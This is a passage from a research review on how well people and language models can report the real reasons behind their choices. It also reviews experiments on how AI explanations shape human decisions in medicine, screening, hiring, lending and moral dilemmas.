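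These two judgments separate bias in how evaluators see the applicant from bias in how they set the job requirements. Uhlmann and Cohen found that evaluators shifted the requirements towards a male applicant's strengths but did not do the same for women. They did not find that evaluators stereotyped applicants by seeing a woman as less tough than a man with the same description. Evaluators who adjusted the criteria to justify choosing a man also considered themselves more objective. In a 2007 follow-up, making people feel objective led them to rely more on their sexist beliefs.

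Tierney and colleagues, who include Uhlmann, used materials from both papers in a new and much more sensitive experiment, and the results were nearly reversed. Male evaluators favoured the female candidates by an average of 0.128 standard deviations, while female evaluators showed almost no preference, favouring men by 0.018. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women, and the average forecast for those evaluators was a preference for men of 0.357 standard deviations.

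This time, the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the traits evaluators saw in the candidates or on the importance they gave each criterion, so the criteria did not simply follow the preference. Only evaluators who thought of themselves as highly objective tended to build their criteria around one gender, in this case the women. This is weak evidence for the original mechanism, because it appeared only in a subgroup and in the opposite direction.

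Men were more likely to favour women if they had taken part in similar studies before or strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Tierney and colleagues think fear of looking sexist is the explanation that best fits the data, since men report more of that fear than women but less support for feminism. The original experiments were also small and more than fifteen years old, and attitudes may have changed since. Participants asked to compare a man and a woman for police chief can guess fairly easily what the experiment is about, so their choices may reflect how they want to look rather than how they hire.

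The replication did not repeat the foreman experiment, so it does not directly test Norton and colleagues' result. But both sets of original experiments rest on evaluators favouring men for stereotypically male jobs, and they date from about the same time. The replication therefore weakens the foreman experiment as evidence of how people choose today. The argument from the swap still applies if people favour either group.

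### Reasons for removing a juror

Courts have to assess stated reasons of this kind. In the United States, lawyers can use peremptory challenges to remove some prospective jurors without showing that they would be biased. Since the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Batson v. Kentucky*, they have not been allowed to do this because of a juror's race. A prosecutor accused of doing so must offer a race-neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

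Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested how reliable such explanations are. College students, advanced law students and practising attorneys each played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. They considered two prospective jurors who might both worry a prosecutor, one familiar with police misconduct and the other sceptical about statistics. The researchers varied which of the two was Black.

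*Racial Bias in Jury Selection is Common Yet Denied, Study Finds* (2007) reports that all three groups removed Black jurors at higher rates than white jurors but rarely mentioned race. A law journal article, *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, reports that 96% of participants said their most important reason was either the first juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the second juror's scepticism about statistics.

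The 96% figure is weak evidence by itself. Prosecutors who paid no attention to race would also have named one of these two features, because the experiment offered little else to object to. The stronger evidence against the participants is that they removed a juror more often when that juror was Black, and focused on whichever feature the Black juror had, either knowledge of police misconduct or scepticism about statistics.

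Some of these participants may have been lying. Studies of juries consistently find that Black jurors are less likely than white jurors to vote to convict, particularly when the defendant is Black. A prosecutor who wants to win therefore has a tactical motive to remove Black jurors, whatever he feels about Black people, and a legal motive to hide that he considered race. Sommers and Norton write that people can explain themselves convincingly while unaware that race influenced them, but also that attorneys who use race deliberately would be unlikely to admit it. Fear of breaking the law can't fully explain the reluctance to cite race, because they found the same reluctance in people who did not know about the *Batson* rule. Those people could still have been hiding race's influence because they knew it would look bad.

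The judge faces the same difficulty in either case. She sees one juror removed for one plausible reason, and she cannot rerun the selection with the jurors' races exchanged. The closest she can come is to check whether the prosecutor kept white jurors to whom the same reason applied. If he removed a Black juror for doubting statistics and kept two white jurors who doubted them just as much, the stated reason does not fully explain the removal. This check will often be inconclusive, because there are only a few jurors to compare and they will differ in other ways too.

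### Choosing the criteria first

If people fit their criteria to the candidate they prefer, one remedy is to have them choose the criteria before they know who the candidates are. Uhlmann and Cohen found in 2005 that when evaluators committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

Committing to criteria beforehand changed whom evaluators picked, so they had not simply been picking the man and then looking for a justification. Either the criteria guided their choice, or they were unwilling to make a choice that the criteria could not justify. In both cases, controlling which reasons were available changed the decision. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, however, and they did not find the original bias, so it is unclear how much discrimination the remedy would remove today.

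Stronger evidence for commitment comes from a different kind of judgment. In 2019, Charles Ebersole ran a large experiment, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, on how parents and people who planned to have children judged research on child care. Participants learned about studies that used either random assignment or statistical matching to compare home care with day care. The research method corresponds to the qualification, and the conclusion that people already believe corresponds to the favoured candidate. Participants who had made no commitment rejected a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared among those who had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw any results.

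The same data complicate the charge of bad faith. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope that the research would favour day care. An earlier, smaller experiment had found that such people judged research in line with their hopes, but in Ebersole's data they judged it in line with their beliefs. Looking harder for flaws in a study that contradicts a well-founded belief is not obviously irrational, and Tierney and colleagues accept that it can be defended. The problem arises when people present the method as an independent reason to doubt the result, because they would have accepted the same method in a study that agreed with them.

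Committing to criteria in advance stops evaluators from changing how much each criterion matters, but a preference can still affect how they rate candidates on those criteria. Uhlmann and Cohen's evaluators saw the men and women as equally tough and changed how much toughness mattered, so fixing its importance was enough. An evaluator who sees less toughness in women can keep to the agreed criteria and still reject them. Commitment also helps less when the criteria are vague, because "leadership" can mean education for one candidate and experience for another. And an employer who fixes the weights in advance gives up the chance to learn from an unusual applicant that the job needs something she had not thought of.

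## Comparing the weights people report with the weights their choices reveal

The foreman experiment recorded only one choice from each evaluator, so researchers could not tell which evaluators had given a wrong reason. If the same person makes a hundred choices, researchers can estimate what those choices depend on and compare the estimate with what the person says.

### Estimating weights from choices

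The researchers describe every option by the same few attributes, and vary those attributes from one choice to the next. They assume that the chooser gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results, so that an option's value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Here each x is the option's level on one attribute, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is how much the chooser cares about that attribute. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability of choosing option A over option B:

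P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))).

The probability of choosing A is one half when the two options have equal value, and it approaches 1 as A's value rises above the other's. A larger β means a more consistent chooser. A computer then searches for the weights that best account for the recorded choices. These *fitted weights* don't depend on what the chooser says.

Suppose Nora is choosing a home by size, light and quiet, and her weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The researchers don't know these weights. In the first pair, one home is larger by 0.5, while the other is brighter by 0.5 and quieter by 0.4. Nora picks the larger one, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 is more than 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28. Unless she dislikes quiet, light must matter less to her than size. In the second pair, one home is larger by 0.2, the other is brighter by 0.6, and they are equally quiet. She picks the brighter one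 (0.24 against 0.16), so light must matter more than a third as much as size. From these two choices, the researchers can infer that her weight for light is between a third of her weight for size and all of it, and further choices narrow the range.

The researchers then ask Nora for her weights. If she says 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, her answer has a correlation of 0.94 with the true weights. If she says 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the correlation is −0.65. Correlation compares only the pattern of the weights, so an answer of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would have a correlation of 1 even though each number is half the true weight.

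### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that used this method with 1,144 people in the United States. Of these, 723 made their own choices and 421 watched someone else's. Each chooser saw 100 pairs of options, set out in a table with nine attributes. In two of the experiments, the options were imaginary rental homes that differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they were real films with ratings for qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

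The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with their nine fitted weights, then averaged the correlations across people.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
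|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three most heavily weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their choice method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The reported weights were also close in size to the fitted ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

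About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Someone who always takes the biggest home gets a perfect correlation by naming size alone. Leaving out everyone who relied on one attribute lowers the averages by about 0.05, so they account for little of the result. People who use several attributes can also get a high correlation just by knowing which ones they ignored. Counting only each person's three most important attributes removes most of that advantage. The averages for homes stay high, but the one for films falls to 0.42.

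People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues asked about three shortcuts: using only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute used, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Using or not using these shortcuts gives six possible methods, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Between a third and a half of participants reported the method that best fitted their choices. Some of the mismatches may come from the researchers' procedure, which identified the right shortcuts for only about 80 to 90% of simulated choosers.

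Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. With only nine attributes per person, some of that spread must be noise. None of the measured traits, including reasoning ability, experience with such choices and how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted accuracy. An employer or regulator therefore can't use a person's confidence in their own insight to judge whether their stated reasons are accurate.

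Morris and colleagues described the homes experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44, which was too low. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The same group predicted that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

### Why earlier experiments found less insight

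In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists compared the weights people reported with the weights fitted to their choices, and often concluded that people knew little about their own weights. According to Morris and colleagues, those experiments assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In the new data, only 40% of people did so.

If researchers fit the wrong model, an accurate report can look inaccurate. Suppose Nora only notices which home is larger, so a difference of one square metre counts as much to her as a difference of fifty. A model in which larger differences count for more will fit many of her choices badly, and fitting it may give weight to attributes she never considered. Her truthful report that she cared about size will then match the fitted weights poorly. Morris and colleagues avoided this by fitting all six methods to each person's choices and averaging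 the weights according to how probable each method was.

The earlier experiments also relied mostly on small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences for them. The lack of consequences may have mattered less, since the homes in the new experiments were also imaginary, and people were more accurate about the homes than about the films.

### Deciders and observers

Nisbett and Wilson compared self-reports with the guesses of observers who knew only the general situation. Morris and colleagues instead had each observer watch all 100 choices of one earlier participant, click on the same options, and then estimate the weights and method that person had used. Observers earned more money for more accurate reports, but the original participants did not.

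The deciders were still more accurate than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' averages at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the right method. For homes, then, the observers could infer much, but not all, of what the deciders knew about their weights.

The deciders' advantage might have come from remembering earlier searches for a home, or from a theory about themselves, such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home", rather than from observing their own thinking. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against both of these alternatives. People with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the decider in age, race and other characteristics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two people of the same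 age and background can have quite different ideas about themselves.

A better test would change someone's weights in a way the person could not predict, then check whether the weights they report change too. Morris and colleagues suggest trying this with subtle visual cues. With language models, researchers can train the model to use whatever weights they choose.

### Training preferences into language models

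Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. They used 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. They gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They worked out which option each character would prefer in 50 pairs and trained the models on the resulting 5,000 choices. The training data did not include the weights.

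The models learned to choose as intended, since the weights fitted to their new choices for the characters correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn. In separate conversations, where the models had no earlier choices in view from which to infer an answer, the researchers showed them further pairs and asked only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, without this training, were almost unrelated to those same fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want doesn't explain the result.

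Next, the researchers trained the models to report these weights by giving them the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then repeated this with the halves exchanged. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, the correlation between reported and fitted weights also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

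The result for new characters has a weaker control than the others. A model that hasn't been told Jean Valjean's breakfast preferences will use common sense to choose his cereal, and it can also use common sense to report his weights. The training may have taught the models to observe their decisions better, or just to put sensible guesses on a scale from −100 to 100. Random weights rule out the second explanation only for the trained characters.

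Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the average correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an average of correlations within each person, while the models' figure covers 500 attributes from 100 characters. The people also had no training in reporting their weights. Plunkett and colleagues cite *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) as further evidence that people can report their weights accurately.

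### Reports that bypass the decision

An accurate report may still not be based on the decision process. Training on Macbeth's choices could have made a model choose small flats for him and, separately, stored the fact that he likes small flats. A report based on the stored fact would be true, but it would stay the same if something later changed how the model chose. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They compare it to a person who has read about a common mental shortcut and correctly guesses that she is using it, without noticing herself do so.

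Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they too think it leaves this possibility open. They also point out that anyone with enough of a model's choices can estimate its weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The models' advantage is over an outsider who sees a single conversation, whereas the human deciders beat observers who had seen every choice.

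Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models for a link between choosing and reporting. They trained preferences into openly available Qwen3 models of five sizes, again using only choices. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. Two smaller models' reports correlated negatively with their preferences, so they tended to get the weights backwards.

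Even the largest model learned to choose by the intended weights much earlier than it learned to report its own weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights fitted to its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reported weights correlated at just 0.25 with the fitted ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues did not find this delay in Google's Gemma 4 models, although only the larger of the two they tested learned to report accurately.

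The researchers built 32 pairs of models by training the early and late versions of the large Qwen3 model on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each component added by the new training contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

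So the models that reported accurately tended to use more of the same mechanisms for both tasks, which is evidence against complete bypassing. The location of those mechanisms also seems to affect accuracy. Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly after ordinary training, but did much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the test can't certify any one model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like Freya in Bortolotti's example of the softer nightgown. Singh and colleagues would require a model to represent its own processing as such before calling its report introspection, and a model could use the same information for choosing and reporting without doing that.

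*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that self-reports can keep up with changes in behaviour. Models were trained to explain whether removing a cue from a prompt would change their answer. The explanations they were trained on described each model's behaviour before training, and that behaviour then drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models gave the one that fitted their new behaviour in 63 to 82% of cases, depending on the task, which they could not have done by repeating a memorised description of the old behaviour. But the effect appeared only when the training also kept the models close to their original behaviour, and the explanations concerned single cues rather than weights.

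### Preferences nobody trained in

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tested four families of language models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Weights fitted to these choices predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution in only 61.0% of cases.

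Checking whether a model names the attribute that contributed most under the fitted weights is a stricter test than a correlation, because a model can get the weights nearly right and still name the wrong attribute when two are almost tied. The named and fitted attributes differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Near-ties therefore explain many of the mismatches, but not all.

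When the attribute a model names differs from the one with the largest fitted contribution, the fitted weights could be wrong. The researchers checked 314 such cases by deleting one attribute at a time from both options. Deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59% of cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36%. Random variation in the models' choices would add to both figures, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone. The fitted weights were the better guide to what the choice depended on, but the named attributes often mattered too, so some of the models' reasons may have been incomplete rather than false.

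### How accurate weights and false reasons can coexist

Morris and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that we are "strangers to ourselves". The results refute the general claim that people cannot know what drives their choices. But people can know how much weight they give each factor and still give false reasons in the situations earlier experiments studied.

People can know what generally drives their choices and still give the wrong reason for a particular one. Nora knows that size matters most to her, but she would be mistaken if she said she picked the second home for its size, because she gave up some size to get more light. Morris and colleagues asked people about all their choices together, whereas people in the card trick had to explain one particular choice. Someone who knows what they generally like in a face can still give reasons for choosing a photograph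 they did not choose.

The method also measures weights only for the attributes on the researchers' list. In the stockings experiment the real influence was position, which few shoppers would have listed. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A milder preference for one side would have counted as noise, and they did not ask participants about it. Someone's reported weights could therefore correlate perfectly with their revealed weights on all nine attributes even if they were unaware of another influence on their choices.

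The fitted models assume that weights stay the same across choices, which seems to have been roughly true for homes and films but is a problem for studying biased hiring. If an evaluator values education more when a man has it, a model fitted to her choices over many résumés would show only the average weight she gives it. She could report that average accurately without mentioning gender. To detect the bias, researchers would have to include gender as an attribute and let the other weights depend on it. Morris and colleagues expect reports to be less accurate for social choices, where people may not know about their biases or may not want to admit them.

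The task probably made self-knowledge easier in other ways. People who see a table with the same nine rows a hundred times, with little at stake, are likely to settle on a rule they can later describe. Participants who weighed several attributes also reported them well, so simple rules don't fully explain why the reports were accurate. But a loan officer reading a file has no such table, and may find it harder to tell which details influenced her.

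No one in these experiments saw a persuasive explanation between making their choices and reporting their weights. Suppose a reviewer decides on 100 loan applications, reads that an AI system gave income the highest score, and then rates her own weights. Her decisions are already recorded, so the weights fitted to them can't change. If she reports a higher weight for income than reviewers who read no explanation, the explanation has changed only her account of her decisions. If she reads the explanations while she is still deciding, both sets of weights can change, and researchers would have to measure which changed more.

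## People deciding with an AI's explanation in front of them

Researchers have run many experiments in which people read an AI's explanation before they decide. Nearly all of these experiments recorded the decisions, but very few also recorded people's reasons, so most can't show whether an explanation changed someone's reasons without changing the decision. Their results are mixed on whether explanations change decisions.

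To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see a recommendation and its explanation with people who see the same recommendation alone. Comparing them with people who had no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the recommendation.

### Doses and diagnoses

Doctors who treat sepsis in intensive care must decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Practice varies widely, and there is no agreed best dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both for 16 patients described on a screen. The doctors saw only the case for some patients. For the rest, they also saw either other doctors' prescriptions, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses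 with scores for how much each of the patient's measurements had contributed to them.

The AI's doses changed what the doctors prescribed. When doctors saw the doses alone, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those for the same patients without any help. When the doses came with an explanation, the average difference was 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without an explanation. Doctors took about 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, so they can't have spent long studying the scores.

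Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The doctors may already have followed the AI as far as they were willing to, found the explanation too basic, or settled early on a habit of using or ignoring it. Some doctors commented that the measurements the AI had relied on made no physiological sense. The study also didn't detect a difference, but this doesn't rule out a small one.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the AI's doses when the AI gave explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

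This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it may seem. As a group, the doctors thought the explanations were of little use, and the explanations added no detectable influence. The ratings failed only to identify which doctors stayed close to the AI's suggestions, and a doctor can do that without being influenced, for example if the AI suggests 100 millilitres an hour and she would have prescribed that anyway.

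Measuring doses also misses much of what doctors do with advice. In a smaller, mixed-methods experiment, 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions about real sepsis cases with an AI's help. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI. But the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another, which the researchers called "negotiation". A form that offers only "accepted" and "rejected" can't record a decision to give the fluid now and hold back the vasopressor, or the clinician's reasons for it.

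More recent trials used language models, which can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans, and asked them to write a diagnosis for each case. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

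Decisions clearly changed here, but the AI's accuracy also differed between the groups, because GPT-4 diagnosed the cases afresh in each format. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) when it reasoned step by step and on 15 (75%) when it gave a plain diagnosis. If every radiologist had copied the AI, that one case would have produced a gap of 5 points. Spitzer and colleagues credit the explanations with helping radiologists catch the model's errors. That may well be right, but the explanations could account for much less than the full 7.2 points.

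*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did grade physicians' reasoning. The 44 physicians, in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

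Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 points in average score and 18.3 points in first-choice accuracy. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if the faulty advice did no harm on the other half, it must have lowered diagnostic accuracy by around 37 points on the cases where it appeared.

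In this trial, reasoning and decisions got worse together. The trial can't separate them much further because the reasoning score includes the diagnoses and measures the quality of the reasoning rather than its content, so two physicians who reach the same diagnosis from different evidence could get the same score. The researchers also changed the recommendation, so the physicians may have given different evidence just because they were defending a different diagnosis.

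### Screening ideas and job applicants

Many of the decisions that organisations give to reviewers have no right answer to check against, unlike diagnoses. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs, receives far more proposals than it can support, so screeners first remove the weak ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied this step with 72 experts, 156 community screeners and 48 real proposals on health equity. Some screeners worked alone, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

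Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help, whether or not it included a rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference when the AI recommended a pass or objected on a factual criterion. When the AI objected on a matter of judgment, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

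A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it. Adding rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations, even though screeners complied more with recommendations that came with rationales. A newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports instead that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales more often went along with the rejection of proposals that an independent panel of experts would have let through.

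The newer version attributes this to persuasive text taking the place of independent checking. The researchers had to infer this substitution from indirect evidence, including mouse movements. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, particularly when a rationale was available. These screeners may have checked the objections carefully and then disagreed, but Lane and colleagues point out that they might also have been looking for material to justify a decision against the AI, which would produce the same clicks.

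Explanations can also lead people to neglect information that they have and the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job applicants a company would hire, using ratings for education, experience and, in the second half, personality fit. The AI never received the fit rating, and the researchers told participants so. Fit had the largest weight in the formula that determined who was hired, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Participants made a first decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final one. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

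| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI, fit unknown | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final agreement with the AI, fit known only to the person | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups used what they knew about fit, but those who had read the AI's reasoning gained less from that knowledge. The reasoning changed decisions only modestly, shifting agreement by about four points. The design is strong because everyone committed to an answer before the AI appeared, so people couldn't have used the reasoning to avoid forming their own.

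The experiment did not record participants' reasons, but its design would suit the method of fitted weights. Each person judged 20 applicants on the same three ratings, so researchers could estimate the weight each person's decisions gave to fit and compare it with the weight that person reported. If the AI's reasoning lowered the fitted weight but not the reported one, people would be deciding differently, overlooking their own knowledge while still giving it as their reason.

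### Predictions by people without training

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

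Reliance on the AI differed significantly between the groups, but average accuracy did not. People who read explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the additional correct answers and mistakes roughly offset each other. Marusich and colleagues also asked participants to describe their strategies, but only once, at the end, so each person's answer covered 20 decisions and can't show what they had in mind during any one of them.

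An explanation can only change a decision directly if people look at it, and often they barely do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Any explanation they saw used colour, a bar chart or text to indicate how much each fact about the student had counted. The analysis covered 283 people, who each made predictions about 15 students.

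People spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases, but those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with the first choice of everyone who took this test. Across the whole experiment, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. They seem to have read explanations mainly when the AI disagreed with them.

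When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw a text or bar-chart explanation were more likely to switch to its answer than people who saw no explanation. This counts against the idea that explanations change only what people say. However, a change of AI may have contributed to the difference. Spillner and colleagues tested the group without explanations in a first round, which used a scripted AI, and tested the text and bar-chart explanations in a second round, which used a working model.

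The reading times matter to anyone who keeps records of human oversight. A reviewer who agrees with an AI may approve its work without reading the explanation, but the record will still show her approval next to the explanation. If someone later asks for her reasons, the easiest way to answer is to take them from the explanation, even if she hadn't read it when she approved the work.

An explanation can also change what people decide by giving them something new to consider. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. They overrode the AI's recommendation more often when explanations revealed that it had marked borrowers down for being non-White or female, even though following it would have made the most money.

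Participants whose own bonus depended on repayment, by contrast, still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which Chan interprets as willful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Some people therefore seem to have known roughly what the explanations would show and preferred not to have that information among their reasons. Experiments that show everyone the same explanation can't detect this avoidance because participants have no choice about seeing it.

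### Moral advice with and without an argument

One experiment came close to a pattern in which people's decisions stay the same but something about their reasons changes. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice that an early version of ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers used one answer in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and one against, and showed each either with ChatGPT's argument or with only its recommendation. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

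The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants in each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, in favour | 75% | 78% |
| ChatGPT, in favour | 70% | 77% |
| Moral advisor, against | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, against | 27% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, but adding an argument to it made almost none. None of the four differences between the columns is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures, assuming groups of similar size, suggests that agreement with the advice was on average about 3 points lower when it came with an argument (95% interval from 8 points lower to 1.5 points higher). The arguments may therefore have made the advice slightly less persuasive, but they can't have made it much more persuasive.

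Participants did notice the arguments, rating the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it included an argument and 3.29 when it didn't. The difference was nearly the same for the moral advisor's advice. If plausibility led people to follow the advice, more of them should have followed the version with an argument. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people follow advice because it gets them out of a painful dilemma, then justify having followed it.

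Krügel and colleagues find further support in the ratings from people who followed advice that came with an argument. These participants rated ChatGPT lower than the moral advisor on moral authority (2.79 against 3.19) but rated its advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the advice was the same. The researchers suggest that people who couldn't appeal to the chatbot's authority made up for it by finding its advice more convincing.

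This result has other possible explanations. People who expect little of a chatbot may be impressed by a competent paragraph that would seem ordinary from a moral advisor. The comparison also includes only participants who followed the advice, and different kinds of people may have followed each advisor. Among all participants, the gap in plausibility for advice with an argument was much smaller, at 3.95 against 3.76.

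The plausibility ratings describe the advice, not participants' reasons for their own judgments. Participants may have been right that advice is more plausible when it comes with an argument. To learn whether the argument had changed their reasons, the researchers would have had to ask participants why they judged as they did and check whether the answers borrowed from ChatGPT's text. The result is therefore direct evidence about decisions but only indirect evidence about reasons.

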